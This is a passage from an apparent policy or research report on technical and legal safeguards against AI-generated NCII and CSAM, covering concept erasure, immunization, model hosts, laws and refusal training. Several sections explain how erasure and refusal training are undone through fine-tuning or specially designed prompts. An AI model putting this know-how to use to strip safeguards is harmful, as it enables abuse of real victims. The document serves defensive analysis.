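Kamachee and colleagues add that safeguards reduce accidental exposure, keep abusive tools from becoming normal, and make it easier for the law to target people who deliberately get around them. Q measures how long a persistent user needs, so it does not capture any of these benefits. A safeguard can leave Q almost unchanged while discouraging many other people from starting.

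But most users can avoid the extra effort by downloading an adapter that somebody else has made. Creţu and colleagues also mention tutorials that require little technical skill and web services that adapt a model to a particular person in one click. A teenager with no knowledge of machine learning can use these, so the obstacle that Kamachee and colleagues describe lasts only while ready-made adapters and services are hard to find.

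The evidence for deterrence is also indirect. Neither the usage figures for Stable Diffusion 2 nor the studies of online piracy show how many people would give up if every good base model were filtered. The experiment by Creţu and colleagues doesn't show this either, because it measured only what models could produce.

It is fair to say that filtering offers "no protection" against a determined offender who has the weights, but the experiment can't support that claim about everyone who might misuse a model. Kamachee and colleagues are probably right that filtering stops some people, but they have no estimate of how many, and the number is likely to shrink as altered versions spread.

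Filtering is more likely to work in a closed model, where the provider can block fine-tuning or inspect the pictures users submit for it. The provider also sees every failed attempt, so it may notice and suspend someone who needs a dozen requests to get one abusive picture. Creţu and colleagues warn that offenders could spread their requests over several accounts. They tested filtering only on its own, so they cannot say how much it would add to these controls.

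## Erasing a concept from a finished image model

If developers discover that a finished image model draws something it shouldn't, they can filter the training data again and train a new model from scratch. An output filter is much cheaper, but users of an open-weight model can remove it. In 2023 several research groups instead tried concept erasure, editing a trained model so that it no longer produces a given subject.

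Editing a model's weights looked more durable than adding a filter because a user can't delete the edited weights without losing the image generator itself. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced one of the first such methods, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). They argued that removing a concept from a model's weights would make them safe to distribute.

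### Steering a picture while the model draws it

Schramowski's Safe Latent Diffusion uses a similar calculation but leaves the weights unchanged. Stable Diffusion normally estimates the noise in a picture with and without the user's prompt, then exaggerates the difference. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third estimate, for a text c_S that lists unwanted content such as violence and nudity. At each step the software removes noise according to

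ε_θ(z_t, t) + s · [ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t) − γ]

where

γ = μ · [ε_θ(z_t, t, c_S) − ε_θ(z_t, t)]

The bracket in the second formula is the change that the unwanted content makes to the noise estimate. Subtracting it steers the picture away from that content. The software sets the weight μ separately for each number in the latent, and sets it to zero wherever the prompt doesn't seem to lead towards anything unwanted. This keeps the rest of the picture close to what the user asked for. The software can also wait several steps before steering, so that the composition is already set.

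Schramowski proposed four strengths. Where the model would otherwise have drawn a naked person, the medium strength tended to add a bikini, and the stronger ones tended to add more clothing, such as a dress. The table shows the results on I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), the 4,703 user-written prompts that Schramowski also used to compare versions 1.4 and 2.0.

| Setting | Pictures flagged, all categories |
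|---|---|
| No guidance | 39% |
| Weak | 29% |
| Medium | 19% |
| Strong | 13% |
| Maximum | 9% |

The classifiers wrongly flag about 9% of harmless pictures, so many of the pictures they still flagged at the maximum setting may have been harmless.

The technique works only if the model has learned what the unwanted content looks like, because the third estimate would otherwise be useless. Schramowski therefore advised against removing all such pictures from the training data, which is close to what Stability AI had attempted with Stable Diffusion 2.0. But the technique worked even better on the filtered 2.0 model than on 1.4, so the two safeguards can evidently complement each other, at least when the filter misses as much as Stability AI's did.

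A website can apply this guidance to every picture its visitors request, but people who run the model themselves can leave it out.

### How Erased Stable Diffusion changes the weights

ESD performs a similar subtraction during training, so the result ends up in the weights. The developer needs no pictures, only the name of the concept, because the original model supplies everything else:

1. The developer makes two copies of the model. One keeps the original parameters, θ*, throughout. The other has parameters θ, which training will change.
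2. The copy in training begins a picture of the unwanted concept c and stops partway, which gives a noisy latent z_t.
3. The original copy estimates the noise in z_t twice, once with c as the caption and once with no caption.
4. The software combines the two estimates into a target.
5. The software adjusts θ so that the copy in training, when given the caption c, predicts something closer to the target.

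Gandikota and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 training steps. The right-hand side of the formula is the target:

ε_θ(z_t, t, c) ← ε_θ*(z_t, t) − η · [ε_θ*(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ*(z_t, t)]

The first term, ε_θ*(z_t, t), is the original model's estimate with no caption. The bracket is how the concept changes this estimate. η sets how strongly training pushes the model away from the concept. With η = 0, the model would only learn to ignore the concept's name.

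Here is the calculation for a single number in the latent, with invented values. Suppose the original model estimates 0.20 without a caption and 0.50 with the caption "nudity". The concept makes a difference of 0.30, so with η = 1 the target is

0.20 − 1 × 0.30 = −0.10

Stable Diffusion multiplies the effect of a caption by 7.5 when it makes a picture. In the original model, the estimate without a caption is 0.20 and the caption adds 0.30, so the result is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.30 = 2.45. If the edited model has learned the target and its estimate without a caption is still 0.20, the result is 0.20 + 7.5 × (−0.30) = −2.05, which means the word now moves the picture away from nudity.

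The developer also has to choose which layers to edit. Cross-attention layers connect the words of the prompt to parts of the picture. Editing only these layers has a narrow effect, which suits removing a named artist's style because it mainly changes the output for prompts that contain the name. Editing the other layers has a broader effect. Gandikota and colleagues edited those to remove nudity, which Stable Diffusion often produces even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Schramowski found that only 1.5% of the I2P prompts have toxic wording, so an edit that responded only to explicit words would miss most of the problem.

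### What erasure achieved, and its cost to other subjects

Gandikota and colleagues made one picture for each I2P prompt and counted those in which a nudity detector found exposed body parts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 such pictures. Version 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced 417, and version 1.4 produced 134 after erasure.

The count for 2.0 also shows the effect of Stability AI's data filtering more clearly than Schramowski's broader test does. In that test, flagged pictures in the sexual category fell by only a sixth, but with a detector that looks only for nudity, the count fell by 48%. Erasure cut it by 83% after a tiny fraction of the training.

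Stronger erasure removed more nudity but damaged images of unrelated subjects. To measure the damage, the researchers generated 1,000 images of each of ten ordinary objects and checked how often a classifier recognised the objects.

| Strength η | Reduction in nudity | Loss of accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising the value from 1 to 10 removed about half of the remaining nudity, but made the loss of accuracy on objects such as golf balls and petrol pumps nearly five times as large.

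Some subjects were harder to erase than others. When the researchers erased each of the ten objects in turn, the classifier's accuracy on the erased object fell from 78% to 13% on average. For churches it fell only from 74% to 54%, because the edited model sometimes left out the crosses but kept the building. Erasing the French horn worked almost perfectly but reduced accuracy on the other nine objects from 76% to 49%. On average, erasing one object reduced accuracy on the others by 15 percentage points, which a developer would notice in a general-purpose model.

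Erasure worked better on artistic styles. Thirteen participants rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture was by a particular artist. The artists' genuine work scored 3.85 and Stable Diffusion's imitations scored 3.21. After erasure, the imitations scored 1.12, compared with 2.00 when the researchers used Safe Latent Diffusion to suppress the style. The group of raters was small, but the differences are large.

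### Suppressing a concept or removing it

Gandikota and colleagues claimed that their erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Their project page makes the weaker claim that it is "not easy to circumvent". Neither claim has held up well, and the training formula suggests why.

An edited model may fail to draw something because its weights no longer contain the necessary information, or because the prompt no longer activates information that is still there. Prompting the model with the concept's name and looking at the results can't distinguish these cases. ESD trains the model to respond differently to a caption, but its formula doesn't require the network to lose what it learned about the subject. The version that edits only cross-attention leaves every other layer unchanged.

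In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) examined seven erasure methods, including ESD, and recovered supposedly erased concepts from models treated with each one, without changing any weights. But their test worked much less well on concepts that a model had never learned properly. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), which proposes a newer method, notes that many erasure approaches still leave traces of the concept.

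Erasure can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat it. A number called a seed determines the random noise from which a picture starts. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that an edited model can pass a safety test with one seed and produce the unwanted content with another, because brief erasure training doesn't cover the whole range of starting noise. Longer training could cover more of it but may damage the model's other pictures. A developer who tests each prompt only once may therefore publish a model that produces the unwanted content when someone repeats a prompt several times.

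In *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), three newer methods held up considerably better than ESD against prompts designed to bring the concept back. The most robust, ConceptPrune, sets the neurons associated with the concept to zero, which is closer to removing the concept than to suppressing it. However, these tests assumed that the attacker doesn't change the model's weights, and a user who has downloaded a model can change them.

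### Why brief training brings a concept back

A network with one internal feature and one connection is enough to show why relearning is fast. Let h be the strength of a feature that the network learned in its original training, such as the shape of a body, and let w be the connection that puts this feature into the picture. The result is

y = w × h

The original model has w = 1 and h = 1, so y = 1. Suppose erasure sets w to 0 and leaves h alone, so the model no longer draws the subject. If someone then fine-tunes the model towards y = 1, and each step adds 0.2 × h × (1 − y) to w, y is back to 0.89 after ten steps.

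Suppose instead that erasure had also reduced the feature itself, to h = 0.1. Each step then changes w far less, and each change in w has less effect on y. After ten steps y is only 0.02. Fine-tuning could eventually rebuild the feature too, but that takes longer than restoring a connection to a feature that still works.

Experiments on real networks, which have hundreds of millions of connections, show the same pattern. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, cite earlier studies in which as few as 20 training steps on harmful pictures largely restored what several methods had erased. When the team itself fine-tuned edited models on entirely harmless data, harmful output could still return to nearly its level before erasure.

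This second result is a problem for ordinary users. Someone building a children's app, for example, might choose an edited model because it seems safe. They could then undo the safeguard by training the model on drawings of animals, and might not think to test for nudity afterwards.

Li and colleagues suspect that the usual training objective is the cause. It makes the model safe at its current parameter values but doesn't account for nearby values, which a little further training can reach.

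### Making relearning slower

Li and colleagues' answer, ResAlign, includes future fine-tuning in the objective. It looks for parameters θ that make the following sum as small as possible:

L(θ) + α · R(θ) + β · [L(θ_FT) − L(θ)]

L is high when the model is good at producing harmful pictures. R measures how much the edited model's noise estimates differ from the original model's on ordinary prompts. Earlier erasure methods typically use only these two terms. In the third term, θ_FT is the parameters after simulated fine-tuning, so the bracket measures how much harmful ability fine-tuning would restore. The numbers α and β set how much each term counts.

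During training, ResAlign simulates many kinds of fine-tuning because the developer cannot know which kind a user will choose. Li and colleagues report that it kept models safer after fine-tuning than earlier methods did, including when the new data contained some harmful pictures.

A related approach, immunization, is meant to make a model hard to train on a particular subject. An early method, IMMA, simulates malicious fine-tuning and searches for parameters from which that fine-tuning works poorly. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, found that IMMA worked but made the model worse at harmless subjects and harder to fine-tune on them. Their method is meant to avoid these side effects by alternating between two kinds of training step.

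In one kind, the software trains the whole U-Net on safe pictures in the normal way, which preserves its ordinary abilities. In the other, it uses pictures of the unwanted concept and changes only the cross-attention layers, with two aims:

- to increase the model's error when it estimates the noise in those pictures;
- to make the activity inside the network, layer by layer, resemble random noise.

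The second aim, scrambling the inner layers, addresses the weakness in the example above. A network can give useless answers about a subject while its inner layers still hold plenty of information about it, and fine-tuning can then reconnect that information to the output. Scrambling is meant to leave less to reconnect. Abdalla and colleagues adapted the idea from a defence for language models.

The researchers tested GIFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 26 objects, ten artistic styles and sexual content. For the styles and the sexual content, they used 20 pictures to immunize the model and 20 others to attack it. The table compares GIFT with ESD and IMMA.

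| Method | Fine-tuning on Van Gogh's style | Fine-tuning on sexual content | Fine-tuning on harmless subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Style returns by step 100 | Content returns quickly | Works |
| IMMA | Only noise | Blocked | Works poorly |
| GIFT | Blocked until about step 600 | Blocked at steps 500, 1,000 and 2,500 | Works |

After step 600, the GIFT model began to reproduce the Van Gogh pictures it was being trained on, but it still couldn't apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat. GIFT also blocked relearning through a LoRA adapter, although the researchers hadn't prepared the model for that. IMMA needs a separate round of immunization for each type of fine-tuning.

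GIFT resisted the attack through step 2,500, the last step Abdalla and colleagues showed, so the protection may have lasted longer. But the evidence is sample pictures from an attack with only 20 training images, and the Van Gogh result shows that resistance can weaken much sooner for another subject. The developers also tested the method themselves, on a model from 2022. Someone with thousands of pictures or a different training method might succeed where this attack failed, and the researchers say that GIFT does not guarantee full immunity.

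Even 2,500 steps is not much of a delay. If each step took one second, they would take about 42 minutes. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 for 1.4 million steps, more than 500 times as many. GIFT clearly improves on ESD, which let Van Gogh's style return within 100 steps, but these results are far from Creţu and colleagues' ideal that altering a model should take about as much effort as training a new one.

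GIFT appears to harm ordinary use less than IMMA does. On safe objects, GIFT models scored about as well as an unprotected model on automatic measures of image quality and prompt matching. The researchers warn that blocking a subject may still worsen images of harmless subjects that look similar. Blocking sexual content, for example, could affect swimwear, medical illustrations or classical paintings. Another 1,000 steps of training on a harmless landscape prompt improved ordinary pictures and, unexpectedly, strengthened resistance to relearning sexual content. Abdalla and colleagues left the explanation to future work.

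### What the developer has to specify in advance

All these methods need a target. ESD needs a name that the model already associates with the unwanted subject, and GIFT needs a representative set of pictures, which Abdalla and colleagues admit may be hard to collect. GIFT also handles only one concept at a time. *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (2024) extends IMMA to several concepts, but a general-purpose model would need protection against many more.

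These requirements limit what erasure can do about the two worst kinds of abuse. A developer cannot lawfully collect CSAM to immunize a model against it, so the practical targets are nudity or children, and erasing either causes the same loss of harmless pictures as data filtering. For NCII, the developer could erase the names and faces of film stars, but most of the people requested by users of the 4chan board were private individuals. A model has usually learned nothing about them to erase, and immunizing it against each one would require knowing the victims beforehand and collecting their photographs.

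## Release decisions, model hosts and the law

Data filtering and concept erasure can hinder abuse only if developers apply them before publishing a model. After publication, model hosts and the makers of apps and websites largely decide how easy the model is to find and use. Since 2025, payment companies, researchers and lawmakers have pressed hosts in particular to do more.

### From developer to user

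Kamachee and colleagues trace how an open-weight model reaches the people who misuse it:

1. A developer, such as Alibaba or Stability AI, trains a base model and publishes the weights.
2. A model host, such as Hugging Face or Civitai, stores the files and lets people download them.
3. Modifiers fine-tune the model or make adapters for it, then upload the results to a host.
4. Application makers put one of these models behind a website or an app.
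5. Users make pictures or videos, and some post them on social networks or forums.

Steps 2 and 3 can repeat many times, because anyone can download an altered model, alter it again and upload the new version. People with technical skills can skip step 4 and run a model at home. According to MIT News, Stephen Casper, one of Kamachee's co-authors, told WIRED that an abusive app is often "just an open-source model" that somebody has packaged for users.

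The number of participants grows between the developers who release models and the people who use them. Kamachee and colleagues found only ten widely downloaded families of open video models, and a few hosts distribute most of the altered versions. Fewer than 3,000 accounts uploaded the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai. In *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, Ding and Suresh (2025) count nearly 200 "nudifying" programs that people without technical skills can use within minutes. Such services attract millions of visitors.

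Shutting down one of those 200 programs leaves the rest running, and its customers can switch in minutes. A developer that filters its training data affects everything other people build on the model, and a host that deletes an adapter affects everyone who would have found it there. This is why Kamachee and colleagues concentrate on developers and hosts.

### What developers of video models report

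Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports and licences for the ten video model families and asked all ten developers for more information. Only the developers of CogVideoX replied, and did so briefly. The table shows which developers mention each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Developers who mention it |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content out of the training data | Wan 2.x (one sentence), CogVideoX (by email) |
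| Suppressing sexual content in the finished model | None |
| Testing whether the model produces sexual content | Cosmos, CogVideoX (by email) |
| Repeating such tests after fine-tuning | None |
| Releasing the model in stages | None |
| Forbidding NCII in the licence | Stable Video Diffusion, Stable Virtual Camera, HunyuanVideo, AnimateDiff-Lightning, Cosmos |

The most common measure is a ban in the licence, which takes little effort to write and is hard to enforce. Two sections of Stable Video Diffusion's licence prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery, but the model accounted for 46% of the sexual search results on Reddit.

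The lack of tests after fine-tuning is a more serious gap. In an ordinary safety test, the tester sends requests to the model and examines the results, which reasonably imitates how people use a closed model. Users of an open-weight model can first train it on their own pictures, so for a realistic test, the tester also has to fine-tune a copy as a user might and send the same requests again.

In experiments by Creţu and colleagues, brief fine-tuning undid most of the filter's effect. A developer who tested the model only before fine-tuning would have greatly overestimated the protection.

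These developers could have run such tests at little expense. They could not lawfully test for CSAM, but they could have tested for adult nudity or used a harmless substitute, as Creţu and colleagues did.

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model on its own servers, sometimes with a fine-tuning service, and monitors how people use it. If many users try to make abusive videos, the developer can still change the weights before publishing them. Stability AI did something like this with its beta test in August 2022, but it released the model publicly within two weeks. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that running such a service is a heavier burden for academics and small companies than for large companies.

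The table records only what developers disclosed, so some may have done more. Kamachee and colleagues suspect that the industry routinely omits established safeguards, but say they have too little information to be sure. Companies have a reason not to disclose, because disclosure invites criticism. Outsiders could ask why Alibaba's filter had worked so badly because the company had published one sentence about it, whereas Mochi 1's developer disclosed nothing and faced no such question. Unless a law or a customer requires disclosure, the developers that publish least will often get the least scrutiny.

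### Civitai's ban and the re-uploaded models

Many early tools for sexual deepfakes were on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In 2023 the US National Center on Sexual Exploitation complained that GitHub hosted a face-swapping program whose page linked to MrDeepFakes, the largest American site for sexual deepfake videos. As image generators improved, distribution of the tools moved to Civitai and Hugging Face.

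In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to recreate real people. Its earlier rules had forbidden only sexual depictions of them, so moderators had to guess whether a model was meant for that purpose. Moderators no longer have to guess, but the ban also covers harmless uses such as parody and self-portraits.

Kamachee and colleagues attribute the change to new regulations and to pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle card payments for websites. These companies can threaten to cut off a commercial site's income immediately. But they act in their own commercial interests, and they have no such leverage over people who share files for free.

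The Oxford Internet Institute welcomed the policy in *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* and expected it to remove all of the roughly 35,000 deepfake models in the study by Hawkins and colleagues. Users responded by archiving what they could, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that they had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

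If both counts cover much the same collection, about one model in seven reappeared on Hugging Face, so the ban greatly reduced what people could find on the big public sites. But the models that reappeared may have been the popular ones, and Cui and colleagues found in 2026 that 4chan users were sharing links to a separate archive of deleted models. The ban made the files harder for outsiders to find but probably had little effect on people in these communities.

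Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors, but enforcement was slow. According to Kamachee and colleagues, some of the re-uploaded models stayed online for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. A 2025 investigation by the AI news publication Transformer, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, found dozens of models, with explicit file names, for making pornographic images of famous women. Hugging Face removed only some of them.

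A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* identified one user with more than a dozen adapters for making nude images of political figures, including sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge. Most of the uploaders from the first investigation still appeared to have accounts, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their files.

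The site could have found these adapters with a simple search of its own listings, because the file names showed whom the adapters depicted and that they were for use with a pornographic base model. Deciding whether a portrait adapter will end up being used for pornography is harder.

The number of other such models on the hosts is harder to determine. In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven words that often appear in the names of abusive models and got over 29,000 results. Some of these words are also common in the names of ordinary models, so the total mainly indicates how many files a moderator would have to examine.

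### Demos that run on the host's computers

Hugging Face also lets people use models without downloading them. Its "Spaces" are small web applications, usually free, that run a model on Hugging Face's servers and show the result in the visitor's browser. The site had about 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026.

Visitors to a Space cannot edit the program behind the page, so they could not disable an output filter there, just as they cannot disable one on a closed model's server.

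Few authors of Spaces add one. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, report three investigations of Spaces by the non-profit AI Forensics.

The researchers collected the most popular Spaces in 14 categories on 25 June 2026 and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Of the nearly 500 Spaces audited, about 3% checked the finished output for unsafe content, mostly with the filter that CompVis had published with Stable Diffusion in 2022. None checked the prompts or the uploaded pictures. A code review can miss a filter that runs on an external service, and the language model may have misread some programs, but such errors would have to be very common to change the overall result.

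In the second investigation, seven of nine popular image-editing models undressed a person on request. The researchers used an AI-generated picture of a woman and made no attempt to get around safeguards. The models were described as general photo editors, which would not have alerted a moderator. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse direct requests like these, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026), although they don't catch everything.

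For the third, AI Forensics set up decoy image-editing Spaces and recorded what people submitted over a week. Every visitor got an error message instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 submissions in 33 languages. They sorted these with another AI model and checked the sorting partly by hand. The approximate numbers in this table are calculated from their percentages.

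| Type of submission | Share reported | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all submissions | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual submissions | 655 |
| Aimed at a minor | 6.7% of sexual submissions | 53 |

About 61% of everything people sent was an attempt to undress or sexualise somebody, and 95% of the targets were women. Only 3.6% of the requests concerned recognisable public figures. The researchers could not tell how many of the other people were real and how many were already AI-generated.

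The share of sexual use on established Spaces could be higher or lower than the 73% Bouchaud and Semenzin measured on their decoys. They consider 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised the decoys as sexual. But the decoys were new and never worked, and visitors with an ordinary photo to repair could go to better-known tools. Someone looking for an editor without restrictions has more reason to try one unfamiliar Space after another, and to reword a request when it fails. Even if the share on established Spaces were a tenth as high, popular editing tools would still regularly receive sexual requests.

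The researchers told Hugging Face about their findings before publishing them. They say they aren't accusing the company of creating the tools.

### Hugging Face's reply

After WIRED covered the findings, French and American officials took up the matter. France's High Commissioner for Childhood referred it to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). On 30 July, US Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive to ask how the company reviews Spaces, how many it had removed, and how a victim can report one. She requested answers by 20 August (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

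The letter also says that Hugging Face acknowledged to WIRED a "gap" in the use of safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools, and said it was working on the problem. The company said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan results across the whole platform, but Paul Bouchaud, who led the research, told WIRED that Hugging Face could "easily filter" what goes into and comes out of a system. Some pages promoting undressing services disappeared after WIRED contacted the company, though it is unclear whether that was the reason.

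Hugging Face has a point about the difficulty of scanning everything, since users write the programs in Spaces and each program may handle prompts and pictures in its own way. But the company can find out what a popular Space can do by sending it a test picture, without inspecting every request.

Bouchaud and Faddoul's *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* describes a system that tests whether a Space can make intimate images of whoever appears in an uploaded photograph. One program compares the face in the original picture with the face in the result, and another looks for sexual content. The system checks the face as well as the content because a Space may lawfully produce sexual pictures of invented adults. If the face is still the same person's and the new picture is sexual, the Space has this capability.

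According to Hugging Face's data, 83% of the 55 most trending image-editing Spaces use the same software framework. Other programs can send requests to the framework in a standard way, so one testing tool can cover most of these Spaces. Bouchaud and Faddoul ran their system in August 2026 and found several Spaces that could undress people in images.

They don't say how many Spaces they tested or how often the system was wrong, and they admit that it has gaps. Someone has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match. A nudity detector may miss degrading pictures of clothed people, which some of the decoy's visitors had requested. The system also misses tools that generate a picture of a celebrity from a name, because there is no original face to compare. Even so, the system would be a considerable improvement on a site where 97% of the audited demos had no visible output check.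 A host could test the most popular Spaces first and suspend those that fail until their authors add a filter.

Hugging Face could also test adapters before listing them, but it has its greatest control over Spaces, where it runs the computers.

### What the law covers

Most laws against NCII first covered the images and the people who spread them, but newer ones also cover the tools. The table below compares them as of October 2026.

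| Law | What it covers | Whom it reaches most clearly |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Distribution of intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones | People who distribute the images |
| Arkansas Act 827 (2025) | Image generators without reasonable safeguards that someone has used to make deepfakes | Developers and providers |
| EU Directive 2024/1385 | Making sexual deepfakes of a person and then publishing them | Users who publish |
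| EU AI Act amendments, from 2 December 2026 | AI systems designed to make NCII, or without reasonable safeguards against it; also AI-generated CSAM | Companies that offer such systems, and users |
| UK offences already in force | Creating or sharing the images | Users |
| UK law on tools, passed but not in force in June 2026 | Distributing tools that make such images | Suppliers of the tools |

The US federal law applies to images once someone has distributed them, not to models or adapters. Transformer reported in June 2026 that creating such images was illegal in only some US states and that no US law explicitly banned distributing the tools. Someone who uploads an adapter for undressing an actress may therefore break Hugging Face's rules without breaking any US law aimed specifically at such tools.

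The EU directive has a similar gap, since it does not cover some harm that occurs before publication. It obliges member states to punish people who make a sexual deepfake and then make it available to the public. This requirement does not apply to a person who makes one and uses it privately to threaten the victim, although other criminal laws may. Ding et al. (2026) count creating such images, and threatening to create them, as abuse in their own right, and note that victims often withdraw from online life for fear of harassment.

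The amendments to the EU's AI Act go further. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, they ban systems designed to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it. Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026, and they entered into force on 27 July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The bans on NCII and child abuse material apply from 2 December.

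The ban on undressing apps includes a part about missing safeguards, which seems to cover the general photo editors that AI Forensics tested. These were not advertised for sexual use, but they produced an undressed image of a woman on request. Stan cites the AI Forensics findings as evidence that the ban will miss the source of the problem, because the tools are upstream on Hugging Face. That would be right if the ban covered only products sold for undressing people.

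Deciding who is legally responsible for a Space is harder, because it may combine a model from one company, an adapter from an anonymous user, a program by a third person and a computer run by Hugging Face. The law could treat the program's author as the responsible company, but the author may be a student with no money who uses a false name. Hugging Face is much easier to find and fine, though it can argue that it only provides the infrastructure. A court may also have to decide whether an adapter counts as an AI system, since it is a file that does nothing until another program loads it.

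UK law already punishes people who create or share the images, and the new law would also punish people who distribute the tools. Its wording matters more for a host that carries a forbidden adapter among nearly three million other models than for someone who sells an undressing app, who is an obvious target.

Arkansas Act 827 is the clearest attempt to reach developers. It lets the state's attorney general sue a developer or provider that lacked "reasonable safeguards" if somebody used its technology to make deepfakes. The law's effect on open-weight models depends largely on which safeguards count as reasonable. Stability AI could have pointed to the safety filter that was in Stable Diffusion 1.4 when people downloaded it, but a court that accepted this would be approving a safeguard that did almost nothing against deliberate misuse. Requiring a model to withstand any amount of fine-tuning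 would make it practically unlawful to publish a capable image model, because no known method meets that standard. A workable test would have to fall between these two, such as whether the developer filtered its training data and tested the model after fine-tuning.

Laws that regulate a model's abilities also affect lawful uses. Kamachee and colleagues point out that a model needs nearly the same abilities to generate consensual sexual images as abusive ones, and that some jurisdictions would probably protect consensual "nudification" as free expression. Laws based on consent avoid this conflict but can apply only after somebody has used the tool.

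### Whether safeguards matter once unsafe models circulate

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wan are on many people's computers, and no law or host can recall them. Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that protecting a developer's next model would therefore inconvenience honest users without stopping anyone else.

People who want to make abusive images seem to take up better models as they are released, which contradicts the assumption that they are satisfied with the ones they have. Anyone who wanted sexual videos could already use Stable Video Diffusion from 2023, but most of the videos on the 4chan board apparently came from Alibaba's newer Wan. Likewise, uploads of celebrity adapters to Civitai jumped when Flux came out, although the site already had thousands for Stable Diffusion.

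A safeguard in a new model can therefore be useful even though it doesn't change older models. But the benefit ends as soon as another developer releases an equally good model without the safeguard, or someone shares a version retrained to remove it.

Model hosts influence whether people keep using older models. Many people had kept using Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of the filtered 2.0. IEEE Spectrum asked Hugging Face and Civitai why they still offered version 1.5, given that its training data had contained CSAM.

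Kamachee and colleagues rely on studies of online piracy, which are an imperfect comparison. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, but someone who can't generate a fake nude image of a classmate has no lawful substitute. That person might give up or keep looking, and film sales figures can't show which.

The AI Forensics decoy gives more direct evidence about such people. Its visitors had opened a free web page and typed a request, which takes far less commitment than installing a model at home. If the popular Spaces blocked these requests, some visitors would presumably move on to one of the nearly 200 undressing programs, and others would lose interest. No study has measured the relative size of these two groups, so the size of the benefit is unknown, though very unlikely to be zero.

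Every developer can also make this argument by pointing to the others' unsafe models, and if all of them do, the available unsafe models keep improving. Kamachee and colleagues call this a pretext for a race to the bottom. A company that takes precautions alone may lose users to a less careful competitor, just as Stability AI for a time lost users to its own earlier model. A legal duty such as the EU's reduces that disadvantage because it applies to every company offering a system on the European market. It does little about a developer with no business in Europe, whose weights people there can still download.

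## Where open language models repeated the pattern

Developers of open language models usually train them to decline harmful requests before publishing them, a safeguard that Stable Diffusion did not have. This refusal training changes the model's weights, so users cannot leave it out as they can an output filter. But they can undo it with a little further training, and public sites host thousands of altered models that no longer refuse.

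### What refusal training changes

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It learns most of what it knows during pretraining, when developers train it on enormous amounts of text. Refusal training comes afterwards. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its second generation of open language models, lists the techniques that Meta used:

1. Supervised fine-tuning: Meta gathered requests designed to provoke harmful answers, paired them with safe answers, and trained the model to imitate the safe ones.
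2. Reinforcement learning from human feedback: a second model scored answers for safety, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.
3. Context distillation: Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a request, collected the safer answers that resulted, and trained the model to give them without the instruction.

For supervised fine-tuning, let x be the request and y_1 to y_n the tokens of the desired answer. Training adjusts the parameters θ to make this sum smaller:

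−[log p_θ(y_1 | x) + log p_θ(y_2 | x, y_1) + … + log p_θ(y_n | x, y_1, …, y_{n−1})]

Here p_θ is the probability the model gives to each token of the desired answer, given everything before it. The sum shrinks as those probabilities rise. The formula is the same whether the desired answer is a refusal or instructions for a crime, so anyone with the weights can repeat the training with the opposite answers.

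Refusal training does not remove the information a model is trained to withhold. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Refusal training therefore resembles Erased Stable Diffusion, which changed an image model's response to a concept without removing the model's knowledge of it.

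In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured the safety gap, which they define as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on biochemical and hacking tasks and found that the gap widens as models get larger.

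Suppose, for illustration, that a small and a large model both refuse 95% of dangerous questions, whether or not they know the answer.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it could answer correctly | 20% | 60% |
| Correct answers from the published version | 1% | 3% |
| Correct answers without refusals | 20% | 60% |
| Safety gap | 19 points | 57 points |

A developer who tested only the published versions would see a rise from 1% to 3% and might consider the large model nearly as safe as the small one.

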